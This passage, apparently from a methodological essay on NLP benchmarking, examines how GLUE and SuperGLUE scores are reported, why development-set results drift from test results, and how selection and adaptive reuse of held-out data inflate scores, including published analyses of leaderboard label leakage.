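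Colombo and colleagues give one good reason to prefer rankings. When they dropped tasks at random, the Borda order changed less than the order by mean score. The Borda order is also unaffected when scores on one task span a much wider range than scores on the others. This matters more for benchmarks whose metrics have no upper limit than for GLUE, where every score has a maximum of 100.

Every method requires a choice of weights. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 SuperGLUE entries could each win all their pairwise comparisons under some set of weights. T5, for example, wins if BoolQ accuracy and MultiRC exact match each get half the weight. Equal weights are arbitrary too, but they are public and nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite system. With the plain mean, new entries also don't reorder old ones. Together, these seem to me sufficient reasons to keep the plain mean for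 a leaderboard, provided that readers also look at the task scores.

### Who uses the benchmarks now

By 2020 Bowman doubted that another GLUE-style benchmark could be built soon, and wondered whether models were improving faster than people could write hard tests. One suggestion in the talk was to build datasets with at least 100,000 test examples on which people score above 99%. A score of 99% on 100,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, so such a test could still distinguish between nearly perfect systems. SuperGLUE's smaller tasks have 146 to 500 test examples, which is too few to do this.

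CodeSOTA describes the benchmarks as effectively retired since late 2022 and says that active competition on SuperGLUE ended that year. This refers to attempts to set a new record, and the servers may still accept entries. A researcher who wants an official test score can check the benchmark sites.

GLUE is also still used to compare training methods. Its tasks take little computing time on small models: BERT's developers reported that anyone could reproduce all their fine-tuning results in at most an hour on a single one of Google's specialised processors. Wizwand's *Natural Language Understanding on GLUE*, a page that tracks published results, lists a June 2025 comparison of two algorithms for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Adam, a standard algorithm, averaged 85.7. SCALE, a newer one, averaged almost as high, at 85.5, while using roughly half the memory.

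For this kind of comparison, it hardly matters whether GLUE measures understanding, as long as both methods are tested on the same tasks. But the 85.7 is an average over only six GLUE tasks, leaving out MNLI, QQP and WNLI, so it can't be compared with the human baseline of 87.1 or any leaderboard score.

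## Why papers report development-set results, and how they do it

The leaderboard scores for GLUE and SuperGLUE come from the organisers' servers. Researchers who report development-set scores bypass those servers, often because submission limits leave them little choice.

### What the rules allow

To get a test score, a researcher runs the system on the unlabelled test examples and uploads its answers. Both benchmarks accept two uploads a day from each user, and SuperGLUE also limits each user to six a month. Wang and colleagues say both limits are meant to keep people from fitting their systems to the hidden labels.

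Test labels can be inferred from scores even though the server never shows them. WNLI has only 146 test items, so a single answer visibly changes the score. Someone can upload a set of answers, flip one and upload again to see whether the flipped answer was right. At two uploads a day, doing this for every item would take about two and a half months. SuperGLUE's WSC also has 146 test items, but the monthly upload limit means the same process would take two years.

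Information also leaks without any such scheme. A researcher who uploads three honest versions of a system and keeps the best has learned a little about the test set. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe the leaderboards for MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection for testing search systems. They compare a leaderboard to a game in which everyone sees each player's moves. Every submission leaks something about the held-out data, and they warn that leaks accumulated over a long period threaten the conclusions people draw. A limit on submissions per user slows the leakage but does not stop it, because each new user gets a new allowance.

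Some tasks' test labels are also more secret than others. Nobody had ever published the test labels for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, but Wang and colleagues make no such claim for SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, QNLI and RTE, which they built from datasets that other researchers had already released. Someone with the original releases could probably recover many of those test labels and score a system without submitting it to GLUE. The score would not be official, though, and only convention would stop that person from using the labels during development.

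SuperGLUE has stricter rules on data. Systems may train on any public or private data, with a few exceptions, but they may not use the unlabelled test examples during development or share information between separate test examples. They must also use SuperGLUE's own copies of the tasks, because some other public versions split the examples differently. Otherwise, a system could train on examples from another version that also appear in SuperGLUE's test set.

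### Studies that do not fit the limits

Many research questions need far more runs than the servers accept. In one of the experiments in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. They fine-tuned BERT on four small GLUE tasks with 50 random seeds for each version, producing 400 models. An upload can hold one model's answers for each task, so scoring all 400 on the server would take 100 uploads, or 50 days.

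The upload limits rule out using the hidden test sets for larger studies. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 7,200 models on each of three GLUE tasks. Scoring them would take almost ten years at two uploads a day, and a century at SuperGLUE's monthly rate. They also split the data into new training, development and test sets for every run, which is impossible with a fixed hidden test set.

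SuperGLUE accepts any system that can produce predictions, including compressed or altered models, but the number of versions is again a problem. Suppose a researcher removes each of BERT's 12 layers in turn to see how much it matters, and repeats each test with five seeds. With five runs of the intact model for comparison, that makes 65 models per task, or eleven months of SuperGLUE uploads. The researcher can't use the intact model's leaderboard score in place of those five runs, because that score may come from a combination of several models with its own special training.

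The server also returns only overall scores. Researchers need the labels to see which sentences the altered model now gets wrong, or to run a statistical test that compares two models example by example.

GLUE's organisers set a precedent for reporting development-set results. In the appendix that explains the benchmark's submission limit, Wang and colleagues published a table of their baselines' best development-set results as a reference for future work.

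### How the development set came to do two jobs

The limits explain why researchers report results on the development set. This would do little harm if nobody had used those examples for anything else. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) argues that neural networks changed how researchers use development sets. Before, a researcher typically trained several versions of a system, compared them on the development set and confirmed the main finding on the test set. A neural network makes several passes through the training data and can start to get worse on new examples if training goes on too long, so researchers check it on the development set after each pass and keep the version that does best.

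Unlike most other settings, this choice is made again in every run, so the development set in effect becomes part of the training procedure. If a researcher then compares finished models on the same examples, the scores are likely to be too optimistic. According to van der Goot, people noticed this and began to compare their models on the test set instead.

To check, van der Goot randomly sampled 100 papers from each of the 2010 and 2020 proceedings of ACL, the main conference in the field, and counted how many new models each paper evaluated on test data. Half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four, compared with a quarter of the 2020 papers.

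The count is rough. It leaves out baselines and results in appendices, treats runs with different seeds as one model, and counts more than ten versions as ten. A single annotator did the work, and many papers, especially those from 2020, did not say which portion of the data their results came from. The 2010 papers also more often used datasets made for a single study, where repeated testing does less damage. I still find the direction of the change believable, because a study of neural networks usually has more variants to compare.

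The more models each paper evaluates, the fewer papers a test set can support. If a test set can support *N* evaluations before people have fitted their designs to it, and the average paper evaluates *k* models, it can support *N*/*k* papers. If *N* were 1,000, the set would support 250 papers at four models each, but only 100 at ten.

GLUE and SuperGLUE prevent this move to the test set by hiding its labels. Van der Goot thinks hidden labels should be standard, but researchers with many models must then compare them on the development set, which may already have been used to decide when to stop training each one. The survey counted models scored on test data, so it does not show how often this happens on GLUE. Fregonara and colleagues call the practice common, but they cite well-known cases rather than a count.

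### What BERT and RoBERTa did

Two of the papers on that list are BERT and RoBERTa, whose reporting was quite different.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT for three passes over the training data of each GLUE task. For each task they tried four learning rates, which set how much the model changes at each training step, and kept the one that scored best on the development set. The larger BERT model was sometimes unstable on small tasks, so they also trained it several times from different random starts and kept the run with the best development-set score.

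They then made one server submission for each of the two sizes of BERT, and the main GLUE table gives the server's results. The winning run's development-set score was probably too high, because the run had won partly by luck, but the table does not include that score, and the development set served its intended purpose of choosing a run. Fregonara and colleagues describe the search correctly, but they are wrong to treat it as tuning and reporting on the same labels, at least for the main table.

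The BERT paper reports development-set scores in its ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. One ablation removed a training task in which BERT predicted whether two sentences were consecutive. Accuracy fell from 88.4 to 84.9 on QNLI, but only from 86.7 to 86.5 on MRPC, a difference of less than one answer out of 408. Another compared models of six sizes and reported the average of five random restarts instead of the best one.

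These experiments used the same settings as the main ones, so the researchers did not tune each altered model separately. If the learning rates were chosen because they worked best for the full BERT on the same development sets, the full model had a small advantage over the altered ones. That advantage could not plausibly explain the 3.5-point drop on QNLI, but it would matter more for a result like the one on MRPC.

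RoBERTa is a version of BERT that researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington pretrained for longer and on more text. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) reports two sets of GLUE results in one table.

One set of results gives development-set scores for single models. For each task, the researchers tried every combination of two batch sizes (the number of examples the model sees before each adjustment of its weights) and three learning rates. They trained for up to ten passes through the training data and used the development-set score to decide when to stop. They repeated this with five random seeds and reported the median.

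Taking the median protects against a lucky seed. If the five scores were 88, 89, 90, 91 and 95, the paper would report 90. But each score is the best that its run reached on the same development set used for reporting, so the median is still too high, by an amount that depends on how much the score fluctuates during training.

Before any of this, Liu and colleagues had chosen how to pretrain the final version of RoBERTa partly by comparing scores on the MNLI and SST-2 development sets.

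The other results come from the GLUE server, where RoBERTa scored 88.5. They belong to a different system, which combined five to seven models for each task. For RTE, STS-B and MRPC, the researchers started from a model they had already fine-tuned on MNLI.

For its QNLI test submission, RoBERTa followed other leaderboard entries in comparing candidate answers with each other and marking one as correct, which the paper says makes the task much simpler. RoBERTa's QNLI score is 94.7 on the development set and 98.9 on the test set. The difference can't show whether the development score is inflated, because both the system and the task changed.

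Liu and colleagues report that RoBERTa had the best results on all nine GLUE development sets, although their table lists no competitor for WNLI. On the test sets, RoBERTa led on four of the nine tasks. The paper labels both sets of results clearly, but a reader who remembers only the headline can mix them up.

Development-set scores are also hard to compare between papers, because there is no official record of them. The RoBERTa paper gives two SST-2 scores for the larger BERT, 93.7 in one table and 93.2 in another, and credits both to BERT's developers. The BERT paper reports 93.7, the average of five restarts. The two scores differ by only about four of the set's 872 sentences, but researchers have claimed improvements of this size.

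### Keeping the choice and the report apart

Researchers who cannot use the server can still avoid reporting results on the examples they used for model selection. Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier studies of unstable fine-tuning had focused on development-set performance, and they made their own test sets in two ways.

For RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA, they split the development set in half, used one half to decide when to stop training and reported results on the other. This uses no training data, but the halves are small. RTE's 277 development examples leave about 138 for reporting, so each answer changes accuracy by about 0.7 points and the sampling error is large.

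For the four larger tasks (SST-2, QNLI, QQP and MNLI), they studied training on only 1,000 examples. They took another 1,000 from the rest of the training set for model selection and reported results on the whole development set. This is a better arrangement wherever the training set is large. CB has only 250 training examples, so holding out even 50 would remove a fifth of them.

Recent papers on fine-tuning only a small share of a model's parameters, which saves memory, often use a variant of the first method. They reserve 1,000 development examples for model selection, or half if the set is small, and report results on the rest. In this line of work, *NeuroAda* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting a small version of RoBERTa to GLUE by training a number of parameters equal to as little as 0.03% of the model's total. It reports average gains of 0.7 to 1.8 points over several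 competing methods.

The section on GLUE refers readers to an earlier paper on LoReFT, one of those competitors, for the choice of settings and the evaluation procedure. Using a competitor's protocol makes the comparison fair, but readers have to open another paper to find out which examples the scores come from, a detail that matters when the gains are under a point.

Fregonara and colleagues pooled the training and development sets of RTE, MRPC and CoLA and drew a new random division for each run. This also shows how much a result depends on the division, but the scores cannot be compared with those in any other paper.

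Random division can also put sentences from the same document in both the training and the test portions, making the test too easy. Van der Goot mentions this risk in discussing earlier work on parsing. CoLA's sentences come from linguistics publications, where an author often gives several near-identical examples in a row, so I expect it to be vulnerable to this problem.

The table sets out the five main protocols.

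| Protocol | Example | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and report on the same development set | RoBERTa's single-model results (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing by itself; a median over seeds removes the luck of one seed | Scores are too high, by more the more the researchers tried |
| Report on the development set with settings fixed in advance | BERT's comparison of model sizes (Devlin and colleagues) | Selection on the reported data, if the settings came from elsewhere | A method that needs other settings looks worse than it is |
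| Divide the development set, choose on one part and report on the other | RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA in Zhang and colleagues | Selection on the reported data | Fewer examples for both jobs; scores not comparable with those on the full set |
| Choose on examples held out from training, report on the full development set | SST-2, QNLI, QQP and MNLI in Zhang and colleagues | Selection on the reported data | Less training data, which hurts most on small tasks |
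| Choose on the development set, submit to the server | BERT's main GLUE results (Devlin and colleagues) | Selection on the reported data, as long as submissions are few | Few runs, and no results for individual examples |

The third and fourth protocols prevent only the bias that comes from a paper's own choices. If hundreds of papers compare their methods on the same development examples, and journals and conferences prefer methods that score well, the published methods will suit those examples somewhat better than new ones. The server has the same problem, but its limits on submissions make it milder.

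### A trial of an extra split

van der Goot proposes making held-out data for choosing a standard fourth part of every dataset, called the tune split. Researchers would pick the best pass of each run on the tune split, compare their models on the development set, and use the test set only to confirm the result. Machine translation has had something similar, known as a devtest set, since at least 2006, though van der Goot found no official guidance on how to use it. To limit the loss of training data, researchers can add the tune split back to the training set for the final run, once they have settled everything except the stopping point.

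van der Goot tried this on parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The trial used two parsers, one of them built on a multilingual version of BERT, and datasets in nine languages. From each dataset, van der Goot set aside 1,000 sentences each for the tune, development and test portions. In one arrangement, the development set chose both the stopping point and the other settings, and the tune sentences went into the training set. In the other, the tune split chose the stopping point and the development set chose the rest. Both then faced the same test sentences.

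The two arrangements led to different settings on all nine datasets for the BERT-based parser and on six for the other, but the test scores hardly changed. None of the differences in the 18 comparisons was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.8 points, with the tune split scoring lower. The tune split scored higher in eight of the 18, but on average it scored about 0.1 points lower for both parsers. The paper concludes that one parser improved clearly with a tune split, but its own results do not support this.

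So choosing everything on one development set did not lead to worse parsers, which is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who only wants a good model. But the trial does not show that development-set scores are accurate, because it compared the final models on test sentences that neither arrangement had used for choosing. Even when a researcher picks the right model, its published development-set score can still be too high.

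## The same systems scored on development and test sets

A few papers report one system's scores on both sets, which shows how far its development score is from the test score the server returns. The choices researchers make on the development set are one possible cause of a gap. GLUE and SuperGLUE have other possible causes, which can make the development score higher or lower than the test score.

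### BERT on SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues published both development and test scores for their BERT baseline. The last column below is the standard error of the difference, calculated from the sizes of the two sets. It shows how far apart the scores would typically be if both sets were random draws from the same pool. There is no equally simple formula for the standard error of a difference in F1.

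| Task and metric | Development | Test | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ, accuracy | 77.7 | 77.4 | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| CB, accuracy | 94.6 | 83.6 | +11.0 | 5.5 |
| CB, mean F1 | 93.7 | 75.7 | +18.0 | |
| COPA, accuracy | 69.0 | 70.6 | −1.6 | 5.0 |
| MultiRC, F1 over options | 70.5 | 70.0 | +0.5 | |
| MultiRC, exact match | 24.7 | 24.0 | +0.7 | 1.7 |
| ReCoRD, F1 over words | 70.6 | 72.0 | −1.4 | |
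| ReCoRD, exact match | 69.8 | 71.3 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| RTE, accuracy | 75.8 | 71.6 | +4.2 | 2.8 |
| WiC, accuracy | 74.9 | 69.5 | +5.4 | 2.2 |
| WSC, accuracy | 68.3 | 64.3 | +4.0 | 6.1 |
| **Overall score** | **72.2** | **69.0** | **+3.2** | |

The paper lists CB accuracy before F1 for the development set, but F1 before accuracy for the test set. A reader who compares the tables column by column will therefore compare a development accuracy of 94.6 with a test F1 of 75.7.

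CB alone accounts for 1.8 of the 3.2 points. A system that gets 83.6% of CB items right should answer about 47 of the 56 development items correctly, give or take 3. BERT answered 53 correctly, which is lucky but possible. The F1 gap is wider because each of the three labels counts for a third of the score, and very few items are labeled "neutral".

The gaps on RTE, COPA and WSC could also be due to chance. The gaps on WiC and ReCoRD are more than twice their standard errors and in opposite directions, so the development and test sets probably differ somewhat in difficulty. Selection could also have contributed to the WiC gap, since Wang and colleagues trained for at most ten passes, which suggests that they chose the stopping point by development score.

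The same paper reports scores for BERT++, the version of BERT with extra training on related datasets. The extra training raised the overall score by 2.4 points on the development sets and 2.5 on the test sets. These gains agree partly by luck, because differences on two tasks cancel in the average. On COPA the gain was 9.0 points on the development set but 3.2 on the test set, while on CB accuracy it was 1.8 points (a single item) on the development set and 6.8 on the test set. The paper's text gives the COPA gain as 8 points, which matches neither table.

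### A system that never used the development set

The gaps can also be measured for two later systems, GPT-3 and PET, neither of which was fine-tuned on a full training set. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model with 32 solved examples per task in its prompt and no further training. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) list GPT-3's scores on both sets beside those of their own method, PET, which rewrites each task as a fill-in-the-blank question and fine-tunes a much smaller model on 32 examples. Schick and Schütze took PET's settings from earlier work instead of tuning them on a development set.

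The table gives the development score minus the test score.

| Task and metric | BERT | GPT-3 | PET |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ, accuracy | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| CB, accuracy | +11.0 | +6.5 | −2.1 |
| COPA, accuracy | −1.6 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| MultiRC, exact match | +0.7 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| ReCoRD, exact match | −1.5 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| RTE, accuracy | +4.2 | +3.9 | +2.6 |
| WiC, accuracy | +5.4 | +5.9 | +1.7 |
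| WSC, accuracy | +4.0 | −5.1 | −8.3 |
| **Overall score** | **+3.2** | **+1.4** | **+0.1** |

PET's overall scores on the two sets, 74.1 and 74.0, are almost identical, but its scores on individual tasks differ by up to 8 points, and tuning does not explain the differences. The largest gap is on WSC, where the test items are more straightforward than the development items. PET and GPT-3 both did better on the test items. BERT did worse on them, but it had hardly learned the task, since its scores were close to those from always giving the more common answer (63.5 on the development set and 65.1 on the test set).

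All three systems, including PET, scored higher on RTE's development set than on its test set. The simplest explanation is that the 277 development items are a little easier than the 3,000 test items. Similar gaps recur across papers because everyone uses the same 277 items.

An iterated version of PET, in which several generations of models label new training data for each other, shows how unstable CB's F1 is. On the development set, iteration raised F1 from 59.4 to 92.4, while accuracy rose only from 85.1 to 92.9. Scores of about 89 on two labels and 0 on the third would give plain PET's F1 of 59.4, so plain PET probably missed every neutral item. On the test set, the iterated version's F1 was 79.9.

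Comparing one system's development score with another's test score can be misleading. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* plots GPT-3's development scores against reference lines for BERT and cautions in the caption that the two are not directly comparable. It still concludes that GPT-3 needs fewer than eight examples per task to beat a fine-tuned BERT. If the line for BERT is its test score of 69.0, as the caption implies, it is 3.2 points lower than BERT's development score. With 32 examples, GPT-3 leads BERT by 1.0 point when both use the development sets and by 2.8 when both use the test sets.

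### Two systems on GLUE

For GLUE, Wang and colleagues reported development and test scores for all their 2018 baselines. The table shows the best of these, a network trained on all nine tasks together, beside a BERT model from *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018). Before fine-tuning BERT on each GLUE task, Phang and colleagues trained it on a large labelled task such as MNLI if this improved the development score. On four small tasks they also kept the best of 20 random restarts. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their mean, except for QQP.

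| Task | Baseline, development | Baseline, test | BERT, development | BERT, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLA | 36.7 | 33.6 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| SST-2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 88.3 |
| QQP, accuracy | 84.6 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| QQP, F1 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 88.5 | 71.9 |
| STS-B | 73.7 | 73.3 | 90.9 | 88.5 |
| MNLI | 74.6 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| QNLI | 80.4 | 79.8 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
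| RTE | 61.4 | 58.9 | 83.4 | 80.1 |
| WNLI | 22.5 | 65.1 | 56.3 | 65.1 |
| **Overall score** | **67.3** | **70.0** | **82.6** | **81.8** |

The baseline's average score is 2.7 points lower on the development sets than on the test sets, and BERT's is 0.8 points higher, but QQP and WNLI distort both comparisons. On the other seven tasks, the development average is higher by 1.4 points for the baseline and 1.0 for BERT.

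Phang and colleagues also report 80.8 and 80.4 for BERT without the extra training, but the development score probably comes from their replication and the test score from Google's own submission. Their test results on CoLA, SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, QQP and RTE are identical to the figures for the original BERT in *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a rival model. ELECTRA's development and test scores also come from different systems, because its test entry adds ensembling and other tricks.

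### Why QQP's F1 falls

The baseline's QQP accuracy is nearly the same on both sets, but its F1 is 16.5 points lower on the test set. The test set has a different mix of labels, and the size of that difference can be roughly estimated from these scores.

F1 can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of paraphrases the model finds and errors is the number of false positives and false negatives. Per 1,000 development pairs, the baseline makes 154 errors, so its F1 of 0.796 means it finds 300 paraphrases. Per 1,000 test pairs, it makes 157 errors, so its F1 of 0.631 means it finds only 134.

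So at least 30% of the development pairs must be paraphrases. At most 29% of the test pairs can be, even if every error was a missed paraphrase. The true difference is probably much larger. If 37% of the development pairs are paraphrases, as in the dataset as a whole, the baseline found 81% of them. If it found the same share in the test set, about 17% of the test pairs would be paraphrases.

When fewer of the pairs are paraphrases, wrong "yes" answers make up a larger share of all "yes" answers, so precision falls even if the model is just as good at telling the pairs apart. This lowers any system's test score, and it reduces the overall score of each system in the table by about 0.9 points.

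### How memorising lowers the WNLI score

In WNLI, the umbrella sentence, "Nadia lent Ruth an umbrella because she had a spare one", yields two pairs:

1. The hypothesis "Nadia had a spare one", labelled entailment.
2. The hypothesis "Ruth had a spare one", labelled not entailment.

Suppose that the first pair is in the training set and the second in the development set. The training set is so small that a model can easily memorise it, and the model learns to answer "entailment" when it sees the umbrella sentence. On the development set it meets the same sentence with a hypothesis that differs by one name. It answers "entailment" again and is wrong. (The SuperGLUE paper describes this overlap as one of premises. The GLUE paper describes it as one of hypotheses.)

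Two of the 2018 baselines scored 9.9% on the development set, or 7 right answers out of 71. Random guessing would get about 35 right and would very rarely get fewer than 25. The models had learned something that led them to the wrong answer so consistently that reversing every answer would have scored 90.1%. That score would not have shown understanding either, and reversing the answers would not help on the test set, which has new sentences.

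All six baselines trained on several tasks at once scored well below chance, from 9.9% to 32.4%. The six trained on each task separately scored between 54.9% and 60.6%. Three of these scored 56.3%, the same as Phang and colleagues got by always giving the most frequent answer. A model that memorises the training examples does worse on this development set than one that learns nothing from them.

The problem reversed a ranking. On the development sets, an ELMo baseline trained on each task separately averaged 68.7, while the jointly trained one in the table averaged 67.3. Without WNLI, the jointly trained model leads by 72.9 to 70.2. It also led on the test sets, by 70.0 to 66.4. Wang and colleagues used the development average, including WNLI, to decide when to stop training and which of three runs of the joint model to submit, so the faulty set influenced those choices too.

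The baseline gets its test score of 65.1 by always answering "not entailment". That is 8.8 points more than the most frequent answer scores on the development set, and the difference adds 1.0 point to the overall test score. For the BERT model of Phang and colleagues, this gain almost exactly cancels the loss from QQP, so its overall development and test scores are closer than its scores on individual tasks would suggest.

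This also matters to the dispute over whether WNLI is broken. Its development set is a bad guide for choosing a model, but the test set doesn't have this problem, and the people Nangia and Bowman tested did very well on it.

### Large sets, small sets and repeated runs

Development and test scores are closest where both sets are large and come from the same source. On MNLI, the two scores differ by 0.3 points or less for both systems in the GLUE table. On BoolQ, they differ by no more than 1.1 points for the three systems compared earlier.

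SQuAD, the question-answering dataset from which QNLI was made, provides similar evidence. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared the development and test scores of many systems and found that they matched closely, although researchers had used the development set heavily. The exceptions were three systems whose developers had trained them on the development set.

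The overall GLUE score lacks this precision because it weights all tasks equally, including the small ones with wide margins of error. *GRADIEND* (2025), a study of how language models encode bias, reported margins of 1.0 to 2.0 points for its overall GLUE scores. The development sets have 69,711 examples in total, and a simple accuracy on that many examples would have a 95% margin of about 0.3 points.

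Another reason some researchers trust development scores more than test scores is that a fine-tuned model's score varies a lot with the random seed. On the development set they can take the median of several runs, but a submission to the server holds only one model's answers. For this reason, *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models* (2020), which introduces a BERT-like model called Electric, reports development scores in the main text and test scores in an appendix.

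This is a fair point about comparing methods, and CoLA illustrates it. ELECTRA scored higher than Electric on the development set, 65.8 to 61.8, but lower on the test set, 59.7 to 61.5, where each had a single submission. But a median removes only the variation between random seeds, and doesn't correct for easier items or a different mix of labels. Averaged over the paper's eight tasks, which exclude WNLI, the development scores of ELECTRA and Electric are both about 1.6 points above their test scores.

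Part of such a gap may come from selection, but we can't tell how much from these pairs. PET scored 2.6 points higher on RTE's development set than on its test set without being tuned on the development set, and the gaps are only slightly larger for systems whose developers did use that set. Separating the causes requires development and test sets that differ only by chance, like the random divisions Fregonara and colleagues drew.

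## What statistics predicts when the reported data are also used to choose

Chance alone makes a model's development and test scores differ. Choosing a model by its development score also tends to push the reported score up. Simple arithmetic gives the likely size of both effects.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model would answer 85% of all possible RTE questions correctly. Call this its true accuracy. On any particular 277 questions it will get somewhat more or fewer right, depending on which questions they are, so the measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus noise. The standard error gives the typical size of the noise:

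standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of examples. For RTE's development set, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 277), or about 2.1 percentage points. For the 3,000 test examples it is 0.65 points. If a researcher splits the development set in half and reports on 138 examples, it rises to 3.0 points.

Our 85% model could score 81% or 89% on RTE's development set, since each is about two standard errors from 85%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

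This kind of noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so a single measurement of one model is right on average.

### The best of several scores

Suppose a researcher trains ten versions of a model with different learning rates or random seeds, and all ten have a true accuracy of 85%. Their scores scatter around 85%, and the researcher publishes the highest. That version is no better than the others and scored highest by chance, so its score is probably too high. The inflation is the amount by which its score exceeds what it would get on new examples of the same kind.

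If the ten versions made their errors independently, the highest score would on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. On RTE's development set, where the standard error is 2.1 points, that is 3.3 points. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of versions. Its last column accounts for real models making many of the same mistakes.

| Versions tried | Standard errors above the truth | 277 examples, independent errors | 3,000 examples, independent errors | 277 examples, overlapping errors |
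|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions and depends more on the size of the development set. Increasing the number of versions from ten to 100 raises it by about 60%, while shrinking the development set from 3,000 examples to 277 more than triples it.

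Ten versions of BERT will fail on many of the same questions, and this overlap affects how much picking the best one inflates its score. If the development set happens to contain many easy questions, all ten scores rise together, and picking the highest adds nothing to that shared gain. The scores can differ only because of questions on which the versions disagree.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were either both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

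In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula to the test predictions of ten strong GLUE systems. The formula predicts from two systems' accuracies how often both are right or both are wrong. For two systems that are each 85% accurate, it gives about 91%, against 74.5% if their errors were independent. Each system's unshared noise on 277 examples is then √(0.09 / (2 × 277)), or about 1.3 points, so the best of ten looks 1.54 × 1.3 = 2.0 points better than it is.

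The ten systems included different designs such as BERT, XLNet and T5. Versions of one model that differ only in their settings may give the same answers more often, which would make the inflation smaller still. But two points is a plausible order of magnitude for RTE, where Fregonara and colleagues measured gains of 1.3 to 2.8 points from choosing among 30 settings on the reported data.

The calculation also assumes the worst case, that all the versions are equally good. If their true accuracies differ, the highest score partly reflects real quality. Suppose the true accuracies vary by as much as the unshared noise, 1.3 points. The winner of ten then leads the average by about 2.8 points, half of it real and half inflation. If they vary three times as much as the noise, the inflation falls to about 0.6 points. Inflation therefore comes mainly from choosing among many near-equal versions,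 such as runs with different random seeds, and including some clearly bad learning rates in the search does little harm.

Averaging over tasks reduces random error but not the bias from choosing the best version. In a benchmark of eight tasks, each with a development set like RTE's, the random error in the average would be 2.1 / √8, or about 0.8 points, because good and bad luck partly cancel. But picking the best of ten versions separately for each task inflates every score, so the average is still 2.0 points too high.

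### When each choice depends on the last score

So far the researcher has drawn up the ten versions in advance. In practice, people use the scores to design the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study this kind of reuse, which they call adaptive, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It is more dangerous because every score contains a little information about the particular examples in the set, and later versions can accumulate that information.

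They demonstrated this with pure noise. Their simulated dataset had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the strongest 500 in a classifier by simple vote. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples.

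With 10,000 examples the standard error is 0.5 points, so the best of 10,000 useless single-attribute classifiers would score only about 52%. The other 11 points come from combining attributes. Each of the 500 attributes happened to agree with the held-out labels slightly more than half the time, and the vote combined these small advantages.

In theory, if a researcher fixes k models in advance and tests them on n examples, the largest error grows roughly like √(log k / n), but it can grow like √(k / n) if each model can depend on earlier scores. For 100 models, leaving aside constant factors, these expressions are about 2/√n and 10/√n.

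Leaderboards are open to the same problem. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no model. The attacker submits random lists of answers to a task with two possible answers, discards those that score below 50%, and submits the majority vote of the rest. The vote beats chance on the hidden labels by a margin that grows with the square root of the number of submissions, but it would still score 50% on new examples.

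A submission limit caps k. On RTE's 3,000 test examples, the attacker could reach about 61% in a year at GLUE's limit of two uploads a day, and about 53% at SuperGLUE's limit of six a month. Both scores are low, but they show how much information about the labels can leak under each limit. Blum and Hardt call such limits a poorly understood heuristic, since organisers generally set them without a theory of how much a test set can safely be reused.

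A public development set has no cap. The researcher holds the labels and can check a thousand versions in a day.

### Ways to protect a reused set

*The Ladder* is named after a leaderboard that releases less information. The organiser compares each submission's score with the participant's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 85, a submission that scores 85.6 shows as 85, and one that scores 86.7 shows as 87.

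This works because a participant can climb at most 100 one-point steps, however many systems they submit, and learns little from submissions that fail to climb one. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score grows at most like the cube root of (log k)/n, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √k. They also reran a real contest from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, using its 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

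The Ladder, like a limit on uploads per user, is weaker when there are many users. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

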